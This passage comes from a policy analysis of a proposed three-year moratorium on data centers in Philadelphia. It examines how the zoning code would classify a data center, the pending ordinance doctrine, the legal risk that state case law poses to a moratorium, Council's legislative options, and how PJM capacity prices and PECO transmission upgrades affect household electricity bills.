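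With a three-year pause, construction could start in January 2030 at the earliest, and the first building would open around the beginning of 2032, two years late for the first 140 megawatts. But the Bellwether substation would already be running by then, and the customer does not expect to need all 500 megawatts until 2034. A developer who built quickly after the pause might still meet that date.

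The customer's schedule has already slipped by two years, so another two-year delay would not necessarily end the project. It would cost more than the first, though, if the customer had by then signed an agreement with PECO and owed money for power it couldn't use. Council could reduce that risk by acting before anyone signs or by choosing a shorter pause. If it stopped construction only through the end of 2028 and had its rules ready by then, the first building could open about a year after PECO's temporary line was ready.

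## Could a project start before rules exist, and can the city stop it?

A developer needs permits before building, so Hannah Sassaman's warning that one "could break ground today" is wrong about the timing. But she is closer to right that a project could avoid new rules. A developer at the Bellwether District could probably get a zoning permit without a public hearing or a vote, and rules that City Council passed after the developer applied might not cover the project. Council can probably prevent this with a temporary ban, although Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has ruled that townships may not impose one, and no court appears to have decided whether Philadelphia can.

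### How the city would classify a data center

Philadelphia's general zoning code, Title 14 of the Philadelphia Code, applies to every building, so the Department of Licenses and Inspections (L&I) has to fit a data center into one of the code's existing categories. WHYY and Kariuki both reported that the city has no zoning laws governing data centers, but that is true only of rules written specifically for them.

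Section 14-601(1)(e) of the code gives L&I a procedure for uses that don't fit neatly. According to the unofficial copy in Zoneomics' *Philadelphia City Zoning Code*, it works like this:

1. L&I looks for a category whose description covers the proposed use.
2. If none clearly does, or several might, L&I chooses the most similar. It may consider the activities and equipment involved, the number of employees and customers, and the need for parking.
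3. If more than one category is reasonable, L&I must pick the narrowest and most exact.
4. If L&I can't settle on a category, it must deny the permit, and the applicant can appeal to the Zoning Board of Adjustment.

The Bellwether District is zoned I-3, the city's heaviest industrial class. *Table 14-602-3* of the city's code, published online by American Legal Publishing, shows what each of the six industrial districts allows by right, meaning without special approval.

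| Category | Why a data center might fit | By right in I-3? | Other industrial districts that allow it by right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Few workers, little parking, a large enclosed building | Yes | All five |
| Basic utilities | The category includes telephone switching equipment | Yes | All five |
| Business support | The category includes communication services to businesses | Yes | Four |
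| General industrial | Heavy equipment, noise and power use | Yes | One |
| Business and professional office | Some corporate functions | No | Four |

None of these fits well. American Legal Publishing lists employment agencies, copy shops and telephone answering services as typical business support uses, and they have little in common with a 500-megawatt campus. Telephone switching equipment is probably the most physically similar use, since it also fills rooms with electronics and needs few staff. But basic utilities have to be near the people they serve, and an AI data center doesn't.

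L&I's choice of category hardly matters at the refinery site, because I-3 zoning allows by right every plausible category except office. But if L&I classified data centers as warehouses, developers could build them by right in all six industrial districts, including IRMX, a mixed-use district that also allows apartment buildings. If L&I classified them as general industrial, developers could do so only in I-2 and I-3. A decision about HRP's land could therefore affect neighborhoods far from Grays Ferry.

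Opponents could argue that L&I should refuse any data center because a note on the industrial table prohibits uses that the table does not list. L&I does sometimes refuse a use for this reason. The City of Philadelphia's *Use Classification Guide* (2024) says that L&I will refuse a landfill as an undefined use. But Philadelphia already has eight data centers, and L&I presumably found a category for at least some of them. A developer appealing a refusal to the Zoning Board would ask why L&I could not classify another one the same way.

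According to the guide, a zoning permit names a category rather than a particular business, and it normally covers any use in that category. If data centers counted as warehouses, a tenant might be able to put servers in HRP's existing 727,000-square-foot warehouse without a new zoning permit. The conversion would still need building and electrical permits, and a building designed for pallets may not suit heavy cooling equipment. But a moratorium on data center "construction," the word Shawmar Pitts used, might not cover such a conversion. Council could cover it by pausing new data center uses as well as new buildings.

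### The permits a developer would still need

I-3 zoning lets buildings cover 100% of a lot, according to American Legal Publishing's *Table 14-701-4*, so a 40-acre lot could in theory hold 1.7 million square feet on a single floor. Roads, stormwater basins and electrical equipment would reduce that. I-3 also allows electric generation plants by right, subject to further standards in § 14-603(1), so a developer might not need a rezoning to generate power from gas on the site either.

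The zoning permit comes first, because American Legal Publishing's text of the code bars L&I from issuing building permits until the applicant has it. A developer would then need most or all of the following:

- building, electrical and fire-safety permits from L&I
- the Water Department's approval of a stormwater plan, which the city requires for projects that disturb at least 15,000 square feet of earth
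- air permits from the city's Air Management Services for generators or turbines
- any state environmental permits, which the governor's order makes conditional on local approval
- a power connection from PECO, which does not expect to supply the first 140 megawatts until the end of 2029

A very large building might also have to go through Civic Design Review, in which a committee of design professionals and neighborhood representatives comments on the project in public. The comments are advisory.

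All this would take many months, and any of these agencies could demand changes. But their staff would check the plans against technical standards, and could not refuse the project because neighbors opposed it or because the city had not finished studying data centers. Sassaman complained to 6abc that residents have no meaningful process for influencing a project, which is largely correct for by-right projects.

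Neighbors could appeal the zoning permit to the Zoning Board, generally within 30 days, and argue that L&I chose the wrong category, but they would have to be directly affected. In *Spahn v. Zoning Board of Adjustment*, 977 A.2d 1132 (Pa. 2009), the state Supreme Court held that being a Philadelphia taxpayer is not enough to take a zoning case to court. Someone living beside the refinery would have a much better claim to standing than a campaigner from Center City. Council also has standing to appeal the board's decisions, under 53 P.S. § 13131.1.

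Something similar happened in Lancaster, about 60 miles west. Reber (2025), in *Lancaster city data centers face zoning hearing, possible new regulations*, reported that a resident had appealed the city's zoning finding on two proposed data centers. That same week, Lancaster's council voted to start drafting stricter rules. Such an appeal is a poor substitute for rules because the zoning board can decide only whether officials read the old ordinance correctly.

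### Why the filing date matters

Pennsylvania officials generally judge an application under the rules in force when the developer files it. Otherwise a government could wait for an unpopular application and then change the law to defeat it.

The main exception is the pending ordinance doctrine. In *Boron Oil Co. v. Kimple*, 284 A.2d 744 (Pa. 1971), the state Supreme Court held that officials may refuse a building permit for a use that a pending zoning change would prohibit. A change counts as pending once the legislative body has resolved to consider a particular rezoning plan and has advertised a public hearing on it.

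Nothing Philadelphia has done so far appears to meet that test. Mayor Parker's task force is only assigned to study the subject, Planning Commission staff only suggested a new zoning category, and Councilmember Rue Landau's resolution was for hearings on data centers in general and proposed no particular change to the code. Sassaman's warning is therefore accurate if it means that a developer who filed for a zoning permit in early December 2026 would have a strong argument that L&I must apply the current code.

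Filing early would not be very hard, because a zoning application requires a site plan and a description of the use, and the full construction drawings can come later. HRP says its policy is to wait for a tenant, which makes a speculative filing less likely, but it would have a reason to reconsider if Council announced that it was about to act.

A developer's position becomes even stronger once the city has issued a permit and the developer has spent money relying on it. *Petrosky v. Zoning Hearing Board*, 402 A.2d 1385 (Pa. 1979), protects some permit holders even when officials issued the permit by mistake. Courts consider whether the owner acted diligently and in good faith, whether it spent substantial money it can't recover, whether the deadline for appealing the permit has passed, and whether the use would harm neighbors or the public. Council therefore may not be able to fix a wrong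 decision by L&I later.

### Upper Merion and Plymouth

The campaign's main evidence that rules adopted late don't work comes from two Montgomery County townships where Brian O'Neill wants to build. DuChene reported that Upper Merion's new limits on data centers did not cover applications already on file.

The reason is the Municipalities Planning Code, which governs zoning in most of the state. Under section 508(4)(i), 53 P.S. § 10508(4)(i), a township that has received a subdivision or land development plan cannot use a later change in its ordinances against the applicant. This protects developers more than *Boron Oil* does, because the township can't apply even a change that was already pending when the developer filed. A developer can therefore avoid rules that residents have persuaded a township to start writing by filing before the township adopts them.

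Upper Merion's supervisors rejected O'Neill's plan in August 2026, and he sued in September to force approval. He withdrew a zoning appeal on October 19, but in early November he was still pursuing the lawsuits, according to DuChene.

The township may have trouble defending its decision. Section 508(2) of the planning code requires a municipality that rejects a plan to identify the defects and cite the provisions that the plan violates. If the supervisors actually rejected the plan because of noise and smoke that the old ordinance did not restrict, a judge could order them to approve it.

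O'Neill's plan for the former steel mill in Plymouth Township was also still pending in early November. WHYY's *Plymouth Township pushes back against proposed Conshohocken data center* reported in July 2026 that the developer had challenged the township's zoning ordinance and that the township council was speaking out in response.

A landowner's challenge to an ordinance can be riskier for a township than an ordinary application. Under section 916.1 of the planning code, the landowner can argue that the ordinance is invalid, for instance because it leaves no room for a lawful use. A landowner who wins usually gets permission to build on that land. In *Casey v. Zoning Hearing Board of Warwick Township*, 328 A.2d 464 (Pa. 1974), the state Supreme Court refused to let a township defeat a successful challenger by amending its ordinance afterwards.

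These disputes support the coalition's demand to act early, but the danger is smaller in Philadelphia than they suggest. Sections 508 and 916.1 do not apply in the city, so a developer there would have to rely on the general rule about filing dates, and a pending bill could block an application filed after the hearing notice. Philadelphia's Council has more time than Upper Merion's supervisors had, but the extra time helps only if Council uses it to advertise an actual bill.

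A city that acts late can sometimes still apply its new rules to a project already proposed, because developers of large projects often revise their plans. Allentown's council passed restrictive zoning amendments in August, and the developers of a project there were expected to submit a revised proposal, according to Food & Water Watch's *Allentown, PA Council Passes Restrictive Data Center Amendments* (2026). If the revised version counts as a new application, the new rules should cover it.

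### Whether a pause would be lawful

The main legal obstacle to a moratorium is *Naylor v. Township of Hellam*, 773 A.2d 770 (Pa. 2001). Hellam Township, in York County, suspended some kinds of residential development for up to a year while it revised its comprehensive plan and zoning ordinance. Landowners sued, and the state Supreme Court ruled that the township had no power to do this.

The court reasoned that a township has only the powers the legislature gives it. The Municipalities Planning Code lets townships regulate development, but the court treated suspending it altogether as a separate power, which the code does not grant. The legislature had also shown that it could grant a pause explicitly. Section 609.2 gives a municipality that declares its own zoning ordinance invalid 180 days to repair it, a procedure Hellam had not used.

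If *Naylor* applied to Philadelphia, the coalition's three-year moratorium would almost certainly fail. The city has three good arguments that it doesn't.

First, the planning code's definition of a municipality (53 P.S. § 10107) omits cities of the first class, a category that includes only Philadelphia. *Naylor* therefore interpreted a statute that does not govern the city.

Second, Philadelphia has a Home Rule Charter, adopted under a 1949 law that gives the city "complete powers of legislation and administration" over its municipal functions (53 P.S. § 13131). Article IX, section 2 of the state constitution lets a home rule city exercise any power that the constitution, its charter or the legislature has not denied it. Unlike Hellam in *Naylor*, Philadelphia would therefore not need a law that permitted its moratorium, and a developer suing the city would have to find one that prohibited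 it.

The third argument is that Council could draft the moratorium as an amendment to its zoning code, prohibiting data centers until a fixed date, rather than as a suspension of the code. Council plainly has the power to make and change zoning rules, even if the practical effect is the same.

A developer's lawyer could reply that a separate 1929 state law, beginning at 53 P.S. § 14752, authorizes zoning in first-class cities and doesn't mention moratoria either. If a court thought the city's zoning power came from that law rather than from home rule, it could reason as the *Naylor* court did. The lawyer could also argue that a temporary prohibition is a moratorium under another name. The city has the stronger argument, but Council would be taking some risk, and a lawsuit could take up much of the three years.

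HRP might also claim that a moratorium took its property without compensation, but that claim looks weak. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, 535 U.S. 302 (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to nearly all building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The court suggested that moratoria longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism," and Philadelphia's would last 36 months. But HRP could still lease land to manufacturers and warehouse companies, while the Tahoe landowners could build almost nothing.

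### Why a permanent ban is riskier

Pennsylvania courts are suspicious of any municipality that bans a lawful business from its whole territory. In *Exton Quarries v. Zoning Board of Adjustment*, 228 A.2d 169 (Pa. 1967), the state Supreme Court struck down a township's complete ban on quarries. It applied the same approach to a borough's ban on gas stations in *Beaver Gasoline Co. v. Zoning Hearing Board*, 285 A.2d 501 (Pa. 1971).

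Courts ordinarily presume that a zoning ordinance is valid, and a challenger has to prove otherwise. But if the challenger shows that the ordinance totally excludes a legitimate use, the municipality has to justify the exclusion on grounds such as public health or safety. This rule comes from constitutional limits on zoning, not the planning code, so home rule would not exempt Philadelphia.

This is a serious problem for the petition's pledge of "No data centers in Philadelphia." The city would have to explain why none of its industrial sites could safely hold a data center, even with strict limits on noise and emissions. Eight existing data centers, which have caused little controversy, would weaken its case. If the city lost, the developer might get permission to build on its chosen site before Council had any other rules.

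A three-year pause is easier to defend because it has an end date and a purpose. Council could say that it was finishing its rules before allowing more data centers, not deciding to exclude them. That defense would weaken if Council did little work during the pause or kept renewing it. It would also weaken if council members called the pause a ban in speeches, since a developer would quote them.

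A permanent size limit falls between the two. If the code allowed data centers of up to 50,000 square feet, Philadelphia could argue that it permitted the use and only regulated its size. A developer would answer that a hyperscale data center is a different use, which the limit excludes. The city would have a stronger case if it tied the limit to something measurable, such as noise at the nearest home or the capacity of local water mains. This is one reason to wait for the task force's research before adopting permanent limits.

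### House Bill 2496

State legislators have tried to give townships the power they lack under *Naylor*. House Bill 2496 would let a municipality pause data center applications for six months while it wrote rules, without first having to declare its zoning ordinance invalid.

The bill does not appear to have become law. The General Assembly's two-year session ended on November 30, 2026, and bills that had not passed expired, including Senator Katie Muth's proposal for a statewide moratorium. Supporters would have to reintroduce both in the session that begins in January 2027.

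Even if House Bill 2496 passed, it would not directly help the coalition, because it works through the planning code, which does not cover Philadelphia. It could cause the city a small difficulty, because a developer might cite the bill to argue that the legislature considers six months long enough for a pause and that three years is unreasonable. The legislature could also take the decision away from Philadelphia, since it can deny powers to a home rule city by statute.

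### What Council could pass

Council has at least four realistic ways to act.

| Option | What would happen to a new application | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | L&I would refuse or hold it for three years | A court might extend *Naylor* to Philadelphia |
| Temporary zoning ban | L&I would refuse it as a prohibited use until a set date | Repeated renewal would look like permanent exclusion |
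| New category requiring a special exception | The Zoning Board would hold a public hearing and decide | The board might have to approve the project |
| Special rules for the refinery site | L&I would apply stricter limits on that land | Other industrial lots would stay open |

A special exception is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because in Pennsylvania it means the legislature has already accepted the use in that district, subject to conditions. Under *Bray v. Zoning Board of Adjustment*, 410 A.2d 909 (Pa. Cmwlth. 1980), an applicant has to show that the project meets the specific requirements in the code. Objectors who raise more general harms to health or safety usually have to prove them. A data center category with no numerical limits would give Grays Ferry residents a hearing but little basis for defeating a project.

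All four options would follow roughly the same path. A council member introduces the bill, the Planning Commission makes a recommendation, and Council's Committee on Rules advertises and holds a public hearing. The full Council then votes. It needs nine of its 17 members to pass a bill and 12 to override a veto by the mayor.

Under *Boron Oil*, L&I could refuse conflicting applications before that vote, once Council had advertised a hearing on a specific proposal. A developer could still file between the day a bill becomes public and the day the notice appears. Council could shorten that period by having the Planning Commission review a draft in advance and by scheduling the hearing quickly.

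Council can't hold off developers indefinitely by leaving a bill pending. A court could decide that members had stopped seriously considering it, and bills that haven't passed lapse when Council's term ends in January 2028. The bill must also be specific enough for L&I to know what it would prohibit. This favors the coalition, because a one-page temporary ban meets that requirement more easily than a full set of standards.

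No bill is before Council yet, so a moratorium is very unlikely to become law before early 2027. That would probably be soon enough, because a developer at the Bellwether District could wait until later that year to apply for permits and still use PECO's first power on schedule. A bill introduced after the task force issues its report might come too late.

### Kenyatta Johnson's position

Philadelphia has ten council members who represent districts and seven who represent the whole city. Members customarily defer to the district member on land use, a practice known as councilmanic prerogative. The practice is not legally binding, and a majority of nine could ignore it, but they rarely do because each district member wants the same deference in return.

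Because the refinery site is in Council President Kenyatta Johnson's district, a bill with special rules for the site would probably pass if he introduced it and stall if he objected. As president, he also has considerable control over which citywide bills move forward. He does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports a moratorium.

A citywide pause is harder to fit within the custom because it would restrict land in all ten districts at once. Some district members might resent losing control over their industrial sites, while others might welcome avoiding a fight later. The coalition could ask an at-large member to introduce the bill, but it would still need Johnson's cooperation, or nine colleagues willing to defy him over land in his own district.

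## Would a data center raise electricity bills?

Data centers have already raised electricity bills in Philadelphia, although the largest ones are elsewhere. They probably add a little over $100 a year to a typical household's bills. At the rally, Hannah Sassaman warned that data centers can raise bills by "hundreds, if not thousands of dollars." The low end of that range is about right if she meant the combined effect of all the region's data centers over several years. A single data center at the Bellwether District would probably add tens of dollars a year at most, so her range is much too high for that project alone.

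*Pennsylvania's Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers* (Edwards, 2026) reported that PECO's higher price for December 2026 would add $8.91 a month, or 5.36%, to the bill of a household that buys its electricity from PECO and uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month. PECO's figures imply a new bill of about $175 a month, or $2,100 a year. An increase of $2,000 a year would nearly double that bill, and the evidence on data centers shows no increase close to that size.

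### Three ways one customer can affect another's bill

About half of a PECO bill pays for supply, meaning the electricity itself and the power plants that generate it, and the rest pays for delivery. A very large new customer can affect both.

| Cost | What it pays for | Who pays under current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Power plants' commitment to be available in a future year | Customers throughout PJM's region, including data centers |
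| Transmission | High-voltage lines and substations | Mainly customers in the utility's territory, including the data center |
| Distribution | Lower-voltage lines, poles and other local equipment | The data center, mostly in advance |

Distribution costs are the smallest concern. Data centers usually need very little new distribution equipment because most connect directly to high-voltage lines, according to PECO's *Understanding Data Centers and their Impact on the Electric Grid*, a July 2026 slide presentation about a project in Falls Township, Bucks County. The developer pays for any local equipment it needs before PECO installs it.

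The one exception is a credit PECO gives the developer for the distribution charges it expects to collect over the next five years. If the equipment cost $10 million and PECO expected $1 million a year in charges, the developer would pay only $5 million in advance. If the data center then used less power than expected, other customers could have to cover part of the other $5 million.

Shawmar Pitts's complaint that the cost of new grid equipment "falls on us" is therefore mostly wrong about local poles and wires, though more accurate about transmission. But the largest effect on bills so far has come from capacity costs, which are unrelated to new equipment in Philadelphia.

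### How capacity prices rose

PJM holds auctions to make sure the region will have enough power plants on the hottest and coldest days. It forecasts demand, adds a reserve and asks plant owners what they would charge to be available for a year beginning June 1. The price is in dollars per megawatt-day, the cost of keeping one megawatt available for one day.

All the plants that PJM selects in an area receive the same price, even if they offered to accept less. A modest increase in demand can therefore be very expensive. If PJM has to add one expensive plant, it pays the higher price to hundreds of existing plants as well.

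The price for the year that began in June 2024 was $28.92 across most of the region, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). It rose to $269.92 in the next auction, more than nine times as high, and has been above $300 since then.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, has estimated how much of this is due to data centers. It compares each auction's actual cost with what the cost would have been if PJM had left existing and expected data centers out of its demand forecast, and attributes the difference to data centers.

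| Year beginning June 1 | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Charges due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |
| All four | | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion (46%) |

In July, Howland (2026) reported the latest estimate in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Not all of the $63.6 billion will appear on bills, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that shield them from auction prices.

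These estimates also show how much of the increase has other causes. Without data centers, the latest auction would still have cost about $10.1 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for the year that began in June 2024. The two totals aren't fully comparable, because the auctions now include a large part of Virginia that previously arranged its own capacity. But PJM also began crediting power plants with less capacity than before, which reduced the supply counted in its auctions, and some old plants have closed. Governor Shapiro's executive order attributes the record prices "almost entirely" to prospective data centers, which is more than the monitor's figures support.

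The monitor accepts that the region might have run short of power without data centers, but it called that trajectory "relatively slow" in a comment quoted by RTO Insider, and companies would have had more time to build new plants. This is a good argument because PJM held its latest auction only about 23 months before the year it covers, instead of the usual three years or more, and few companies can plan and build a large plant that quickly. New plants and upgrades to existing ones added 525 megawatts across all or part of 13 states, barely more than the 500 megawatts that PECO's unnamed Philadelphia customer wants.

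State regulators largely agree with the monitor. In a statement that opens a study dated September 14, the day of the rally, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission attributes rising prices to growing demand (particularly from data centers), plant retirements and the slow arrival of new plants. The data center industry denies that it is the cause of higher bills, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania Activists Urge Lawmakers to Help Curb Soaring Electric Bills*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the monitor's calculation, at least for capacity.

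### Paying for data centers that do not exist

Most of these charges come from data centers that companies may build but haven't yet. In the auction for the year beginning June 2027, these projects accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion, Utility Dive reported. If companies cancel many of them, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents that state's utility customers, warned PJM in August that its forecast might be too high, citing the drop in Exelon's count of highly probable projects. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the auction it had planned for December. They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

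The Philadelphia request may already be affecting capacity prices, even before anyone applies for a building permit, if PECO has included it in the forecasts it sends to PJM.

### The price cap

Prices would be much higher without a cap that PJM adopted in coordination with the region's governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The price in the latest auction reached the cap of $325. PJM estimates that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost would have been $29.7 billion, which is $13.3 billion more than with the cap. This estimate is rough because plant owners might have made different offers without the cap.

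The cap does not add power plants. PJM still bought 6,831 megawatts less than its target, which means smaller reserves and a greater risk of shortages. PJM also warned that a cap can discourage investment in new supply, so customers could later pay back some of what they save now.

The share of costs that the monitor attributes to data centers fell from 64% to 38%, but this doesn't mean their demand shrank. Once an auction reaches the price cap, more data centers increase the shortage but can't push the price any higher.

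The cap covers one more auction, for the year that begins in June 2029, according to Power Magazine. That year would include only the first five months of PECO's planned service to its Philadelphia customer. After that, the cap will no longer limit how much the customer's demand could raise the price, unless PJM and FERC extend it.

### A household's share of the capacity increase

A household pays for capacity according to how much power it uses when the whole region's demand is highest, usually on hot summer afternoons. The calculation below assumes that:

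- the household uses 2.5 kilowatts at those times, which is plausible for a home that averages about one kilowatt and has air conditioning
- its supplier passes on the full auction price
- the supplier adds nothing for reserves or for power lost on the lines

At $325 per megawatt-day, one kilowatt of capacity costs about $119 a year, so this household would pay about $297. At the old price of $28.92, it would have paid $26, so the increase is about $270 a year, or $23 a month. The real increase in Philadelphia was slightly smaller, because the eastern part of the region was already paying more than $28.92.

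Data centers account for 38% of the charges in the latest auction, or about $113 a year for this household. Over the four auctions, the household would pay about $1,150 for capacity, including roughly $530 (46%) due to data centers.

"Hundreds" of dollars per household is correct for all the region's data centers over four years, including two years that haven't started yet. The total would reach "thousands" only for a very large home or over a much longer period. A household that used five kilowatts at peak times would pay about $1,060 more over the four years.

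The true cost could be somewhat higher because this estimate covers only capacity. Data centers can also raise the price of the electricity itself by making PJM run more expensive plants. If the cap ended and the price rose to $554.72, the household in the example would pay about $210 a year more than it does at $325.

A single Philadelphia data center would have a much smaller effect. Its 500 megawatts would equal about 0.3% of PJM's capacity target. It is very unlikely to cost the household $100 a year through capacity charges, because it would have to raise the regional capacity price by about $110 per megawatt-day, a third of the current level.

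### Who would pay for the Bellwether substation

A project in Philadelphia could affect bills more noticeably through transmission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that speakers at the Planning Commission's July meeting worried customers would pay for new equipment.

In its July slides, PECO said that utilities generally recover the cost of transmission upgrades "through wholesale transmission rates approved federally and allocated by PJM." The process works roughly like this:

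1. PECO builds a substation or line and adds its cost to the total it may recover.
2. FERC's rules determine how much PECO can collect each year, including a profit on its investment.
3. PJM charges the companies that supply electricity in PECO's territory, mostly in proportion to their customers' use at peak times.
4. Those companies pass the charge on to their customers.

The data center is one of those customers, so it pays a share. But under this method, so does everyone else in PECO's territory.

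The table shows what customers would pay if PECO split the cost of the planned substation, or of all the work listed under the request, equally among its 1.7 million customers and charged the data center nothing extra. It assumes that customers pay 12 cents a year for each dollar of construction, which covers the utility's profit, taxes, maintenance and gradual repayment.

| Work included | Construction cost | Cost per year | Cost per customer per year |
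|---|---|---|---|
| Bellwether substation only | $172 million | $20.6 million | about $12 |
| All work listed under the request | $522 million | $62.6 million | about $37 |

At 15 cents instead of 12, the results would be $15 and $46. The cost would fall over the years as customers paid off the equipment.

These figures are probably too high for an ordinary household. Factories, offices and hospitals use far more power than a home and would pay more than an equal share. Customers in Delaware might pay for some of the work there, and the Navy Yard line would also serve other customers. Most importantly, the data center would pay some of the cost, and PECO has a contract meant to ensure that it does.

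Finn gave City Council a higher statewide estimate, a little under $100 per household. But it covers many data centers, so it isn't a good guide to what one substation in Philadelphia would add.

### PECO's security agreements

Since late 2025, PECO has asked data center developers to sign transmission security agreements. PECO's Tom Bonner called each one "basically a take-or-pay contract," according to WHYY's *PECO signs agreements with data centers*. The developer promises to pay a certain amount toward the transmission system whether or not it uses the power, and backs the promise with the ten-year letter of credit.

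Without an agreement, other customers would have to cover the missing revenue if a data center never opened or used much less power than expected.

The agreements are also consistent with PECO's statement that it generally recovers upgrade costs through wholesale rates. PECO can add the substation to the costs all customers share and separately require the data center to pay a minimum amount. Whether other customers pay more depends on whether that minimum covers the full yearly cost of the upgrades. Bonner told Council that "the rest of our customers should not subsidize data centers," but he didn't say how PECO sets the minimum, and the July slides don't include that information.

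The guarantee's length is another weakness, because substations can last 40 years or more. If customers paid off the $522 million of work evenly over 40 years, they would still owe about $390 million after ten years. A data center that closed in its eleventh year could leave other customers paying much of that, although PECO might find a new use for the equipment.

Exelon's chief executive, Calvin Butler, has promised more than the known terms of the contracts appear to guarantee. In *Exelon's controversial play for affordable electricity* (McDonnell, 2026), he says large customers would pay for their energy needs "so costs will never shift to other customers." Kent Chandler, a former Kentucky utility regulator now at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told McDonnell that the contracts don't completely protect customers from higher rates or from subsidizing data centers.

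The agreements also don't cover capacity. PECO acknowledges this, and its spokesperson, Candice Womer, told WHYY that data centers were putting upward pressure on energy and capacity prices across the region. Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's market monitor, said PECO's agreement with Amazon for the Falls Township project didn't address whether the region had enough capacity to serve Amazon without unacceptable costs for all PJM customers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He was right, but PECO couldn't solve this problem alone because it doesn't run the capacity market.

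### Attempts to write stricter rules

PECO negotiates its agreements one project at a time. PPL Electric, which serves much of eastern and central Pennsylvania, agreed to broader terms in a settlement it sent to the Public Utility Commission in the spring of 2026. The settlement would put large data centers in their own customer class, so that households would not pay for the data centers' grid upgrades. Data centers would commit to ten years of service or face penalties, and would contribute $11 million toward help for low-income customers, according to WHYY's *Precedent-setting Pa. rate case would protect residential electricity customers*.

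The commission has recommended similar protections for the whole state, including deposits and payment for infrastructure, but utilities don't have to adopt them. A bill that would have required such rules passed the state House and was pending in the Senate in June. It doesn't appear to have become law before the session ended in November.

Keith (2026), in *Pa. Consumer Advocate Files Complaint Aimed at Forcing Data Centers to Pay*, reported in November that Pennsylvania's consumer advocate had filed a complaint seeking binding rules that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades. The complaint is good evidence that current protections are incomplete. Shapiro likewise concedes in his order that utilities can recover some of these costs from other customers.

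Capacity needs a regional solution. The market monitor wants each new data center either to bring its own power supply or to have PJM buy it separately, through 15-year contracts, BTW Media reported. New data centers would then no longer raise prices for existing customers. PJM has been planning its own separate purchase, called a backstop auction, to make up its shortage. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM postponed the auction in September after FERC approved only part of the plan and questioned who would pay.

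### How a large customer could lower other people's rates

Some costs of running a grid stay about the same no matter how many customers use it. A new customer who helps pay those costs leaves less for everyone else to pay, so a data center can lower other customers' rates if connecting it is cheap enough.

Suppose a utility's high-voltage network costs $300 million a year and its customers use 9,000 megawatts at peak times. They pay about $33,300 per megawatt a year. If a 500-megawatt data center joins and needs no new equipment, the cost falls to about $31,600 per megawatt, a saving of 5% for everyone else. The other customers save money as long as the data center adds less than about $16.7 million a year in new costs, which is what it would pay for 500 megawatts at the original rate.

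These are round numbers, not PECO's accounts, but they show why the cost of upgrades matters so much:

| New equipment for the data center | Added cost per year | Change in other customers' transmission costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% lower |
| Bellwether substation only | $20.6 million | 1% higher |
| All work listed under the request | $62.6 million | 15% higher |

In the last case, the average customer would pay about $26 more a year, even after the data center paid its ordinary share. PECO could prevent this by requiring the data center to pay the rest. The increase would be larger in the early years, when the data center would use only 140 megawatts but PECO would already have built much of the equipment.

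The first phase of the Falls Township project is a much better example of the benefit. PECO said it needed only new meters, and it began receiving power in June 2026. Its owner now pays distribution charges like any other large business, which should help other customers slightly. The next phase may not help them, because it needs transmission upgrades.

Higher supply charges could also cancel out any saving on delivery. When power plants are plentiful, a new customer mostly helps pay for existing equipment. But PJM is now well short of its capacity target, and the research firm Wood Mackenzie expects US data centers' electricity use to nearly double over the next five years, according to WHYY's *Pa. data centers*. Higher supply costs are therefore more likely for the next few years.

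### What a pause in Philadelphia could change

A moratorium would stop a data center from connecting in Philadelphia, but the developer could still build in Bucks County, and the effect on capacity prices would be almost the same. Every part of PJM's region had the same price in the latest auction, so a megawatt of new demand in Falls Township affects a Grays Ferry household as much as one at the old refinery does. Womer told WHYY that prices were rising "regardless of where those facilities locate."

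According to the petition on Action Network, one data center can drive up "neighborhood electricity bills." But PECO doesn't set separate rates for each neighborhood. People in Grays Ferry would bear more of the noise or pollution from a data center next door, but their electricity rates would be the same as in the rest of PECO's territory.

| Where the developer builds | Effect on capacity costs in Philadelphia | Effect on transmission costs in Philadelphia |
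|---|---|---|
| Bellwether District | Shared across the region | Shared across PECO's territory |
| A suburb that PECO serves | About the same | Depends on the upgrades needed there |
| Elsewhere in PJM's region | About the same | Usually smaller |
| Outside PJM's region | Little or none | Little or none |

A pause would therefore save Philadelphians the most if the developer gave up or left the region. If the project moved to a suburb with spare room on its power lines, Philadelphians might save part of the $12 to $37 a year in transmission costs. If it moved to a suburb where the lines needed even more work, they could pay more than they would have for Bellwether.

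The campaign's best reply is that the regional price depends on many local decisions. If every city and township left the problem to someone else, nobody would reduce demand. There is also some evidence that local opposition can affect prices even before it is clear whether a data center will open. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel argued that PJM's forecast was too high, partly because of the "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals of data centers." If utilities expect fewer projects to win approval, they should forecast less demand, and PJM should need to buy less capacity.

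A moratorium in Philadelphia would have little effect on bills unless other places did the same. Removing 500 megawatts of demand from PJM's latest auction would have slightly reduced the shortage but not the price, because PJM was more than 6,800 megawatts short and the price was already at the cap. Without a cap, the same reduction could save each customer a few dollars a year. Across PECO's 1.7 million customers, $5 each would total $8.5 million a year.

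A pause could be more useful as a way to wait for better rules on who pays. FERC, PJM and the state may settle several of these questions over the next three years. A data center that came to Philadelphia after that might have to supply its own power and pay for all the upgrades it needs, while one that signed an agreement with PECO now could keep the older terms. This argument is stronger than the claim about thousands of dollars, though the city can't be sure the new rules will be finished in time.

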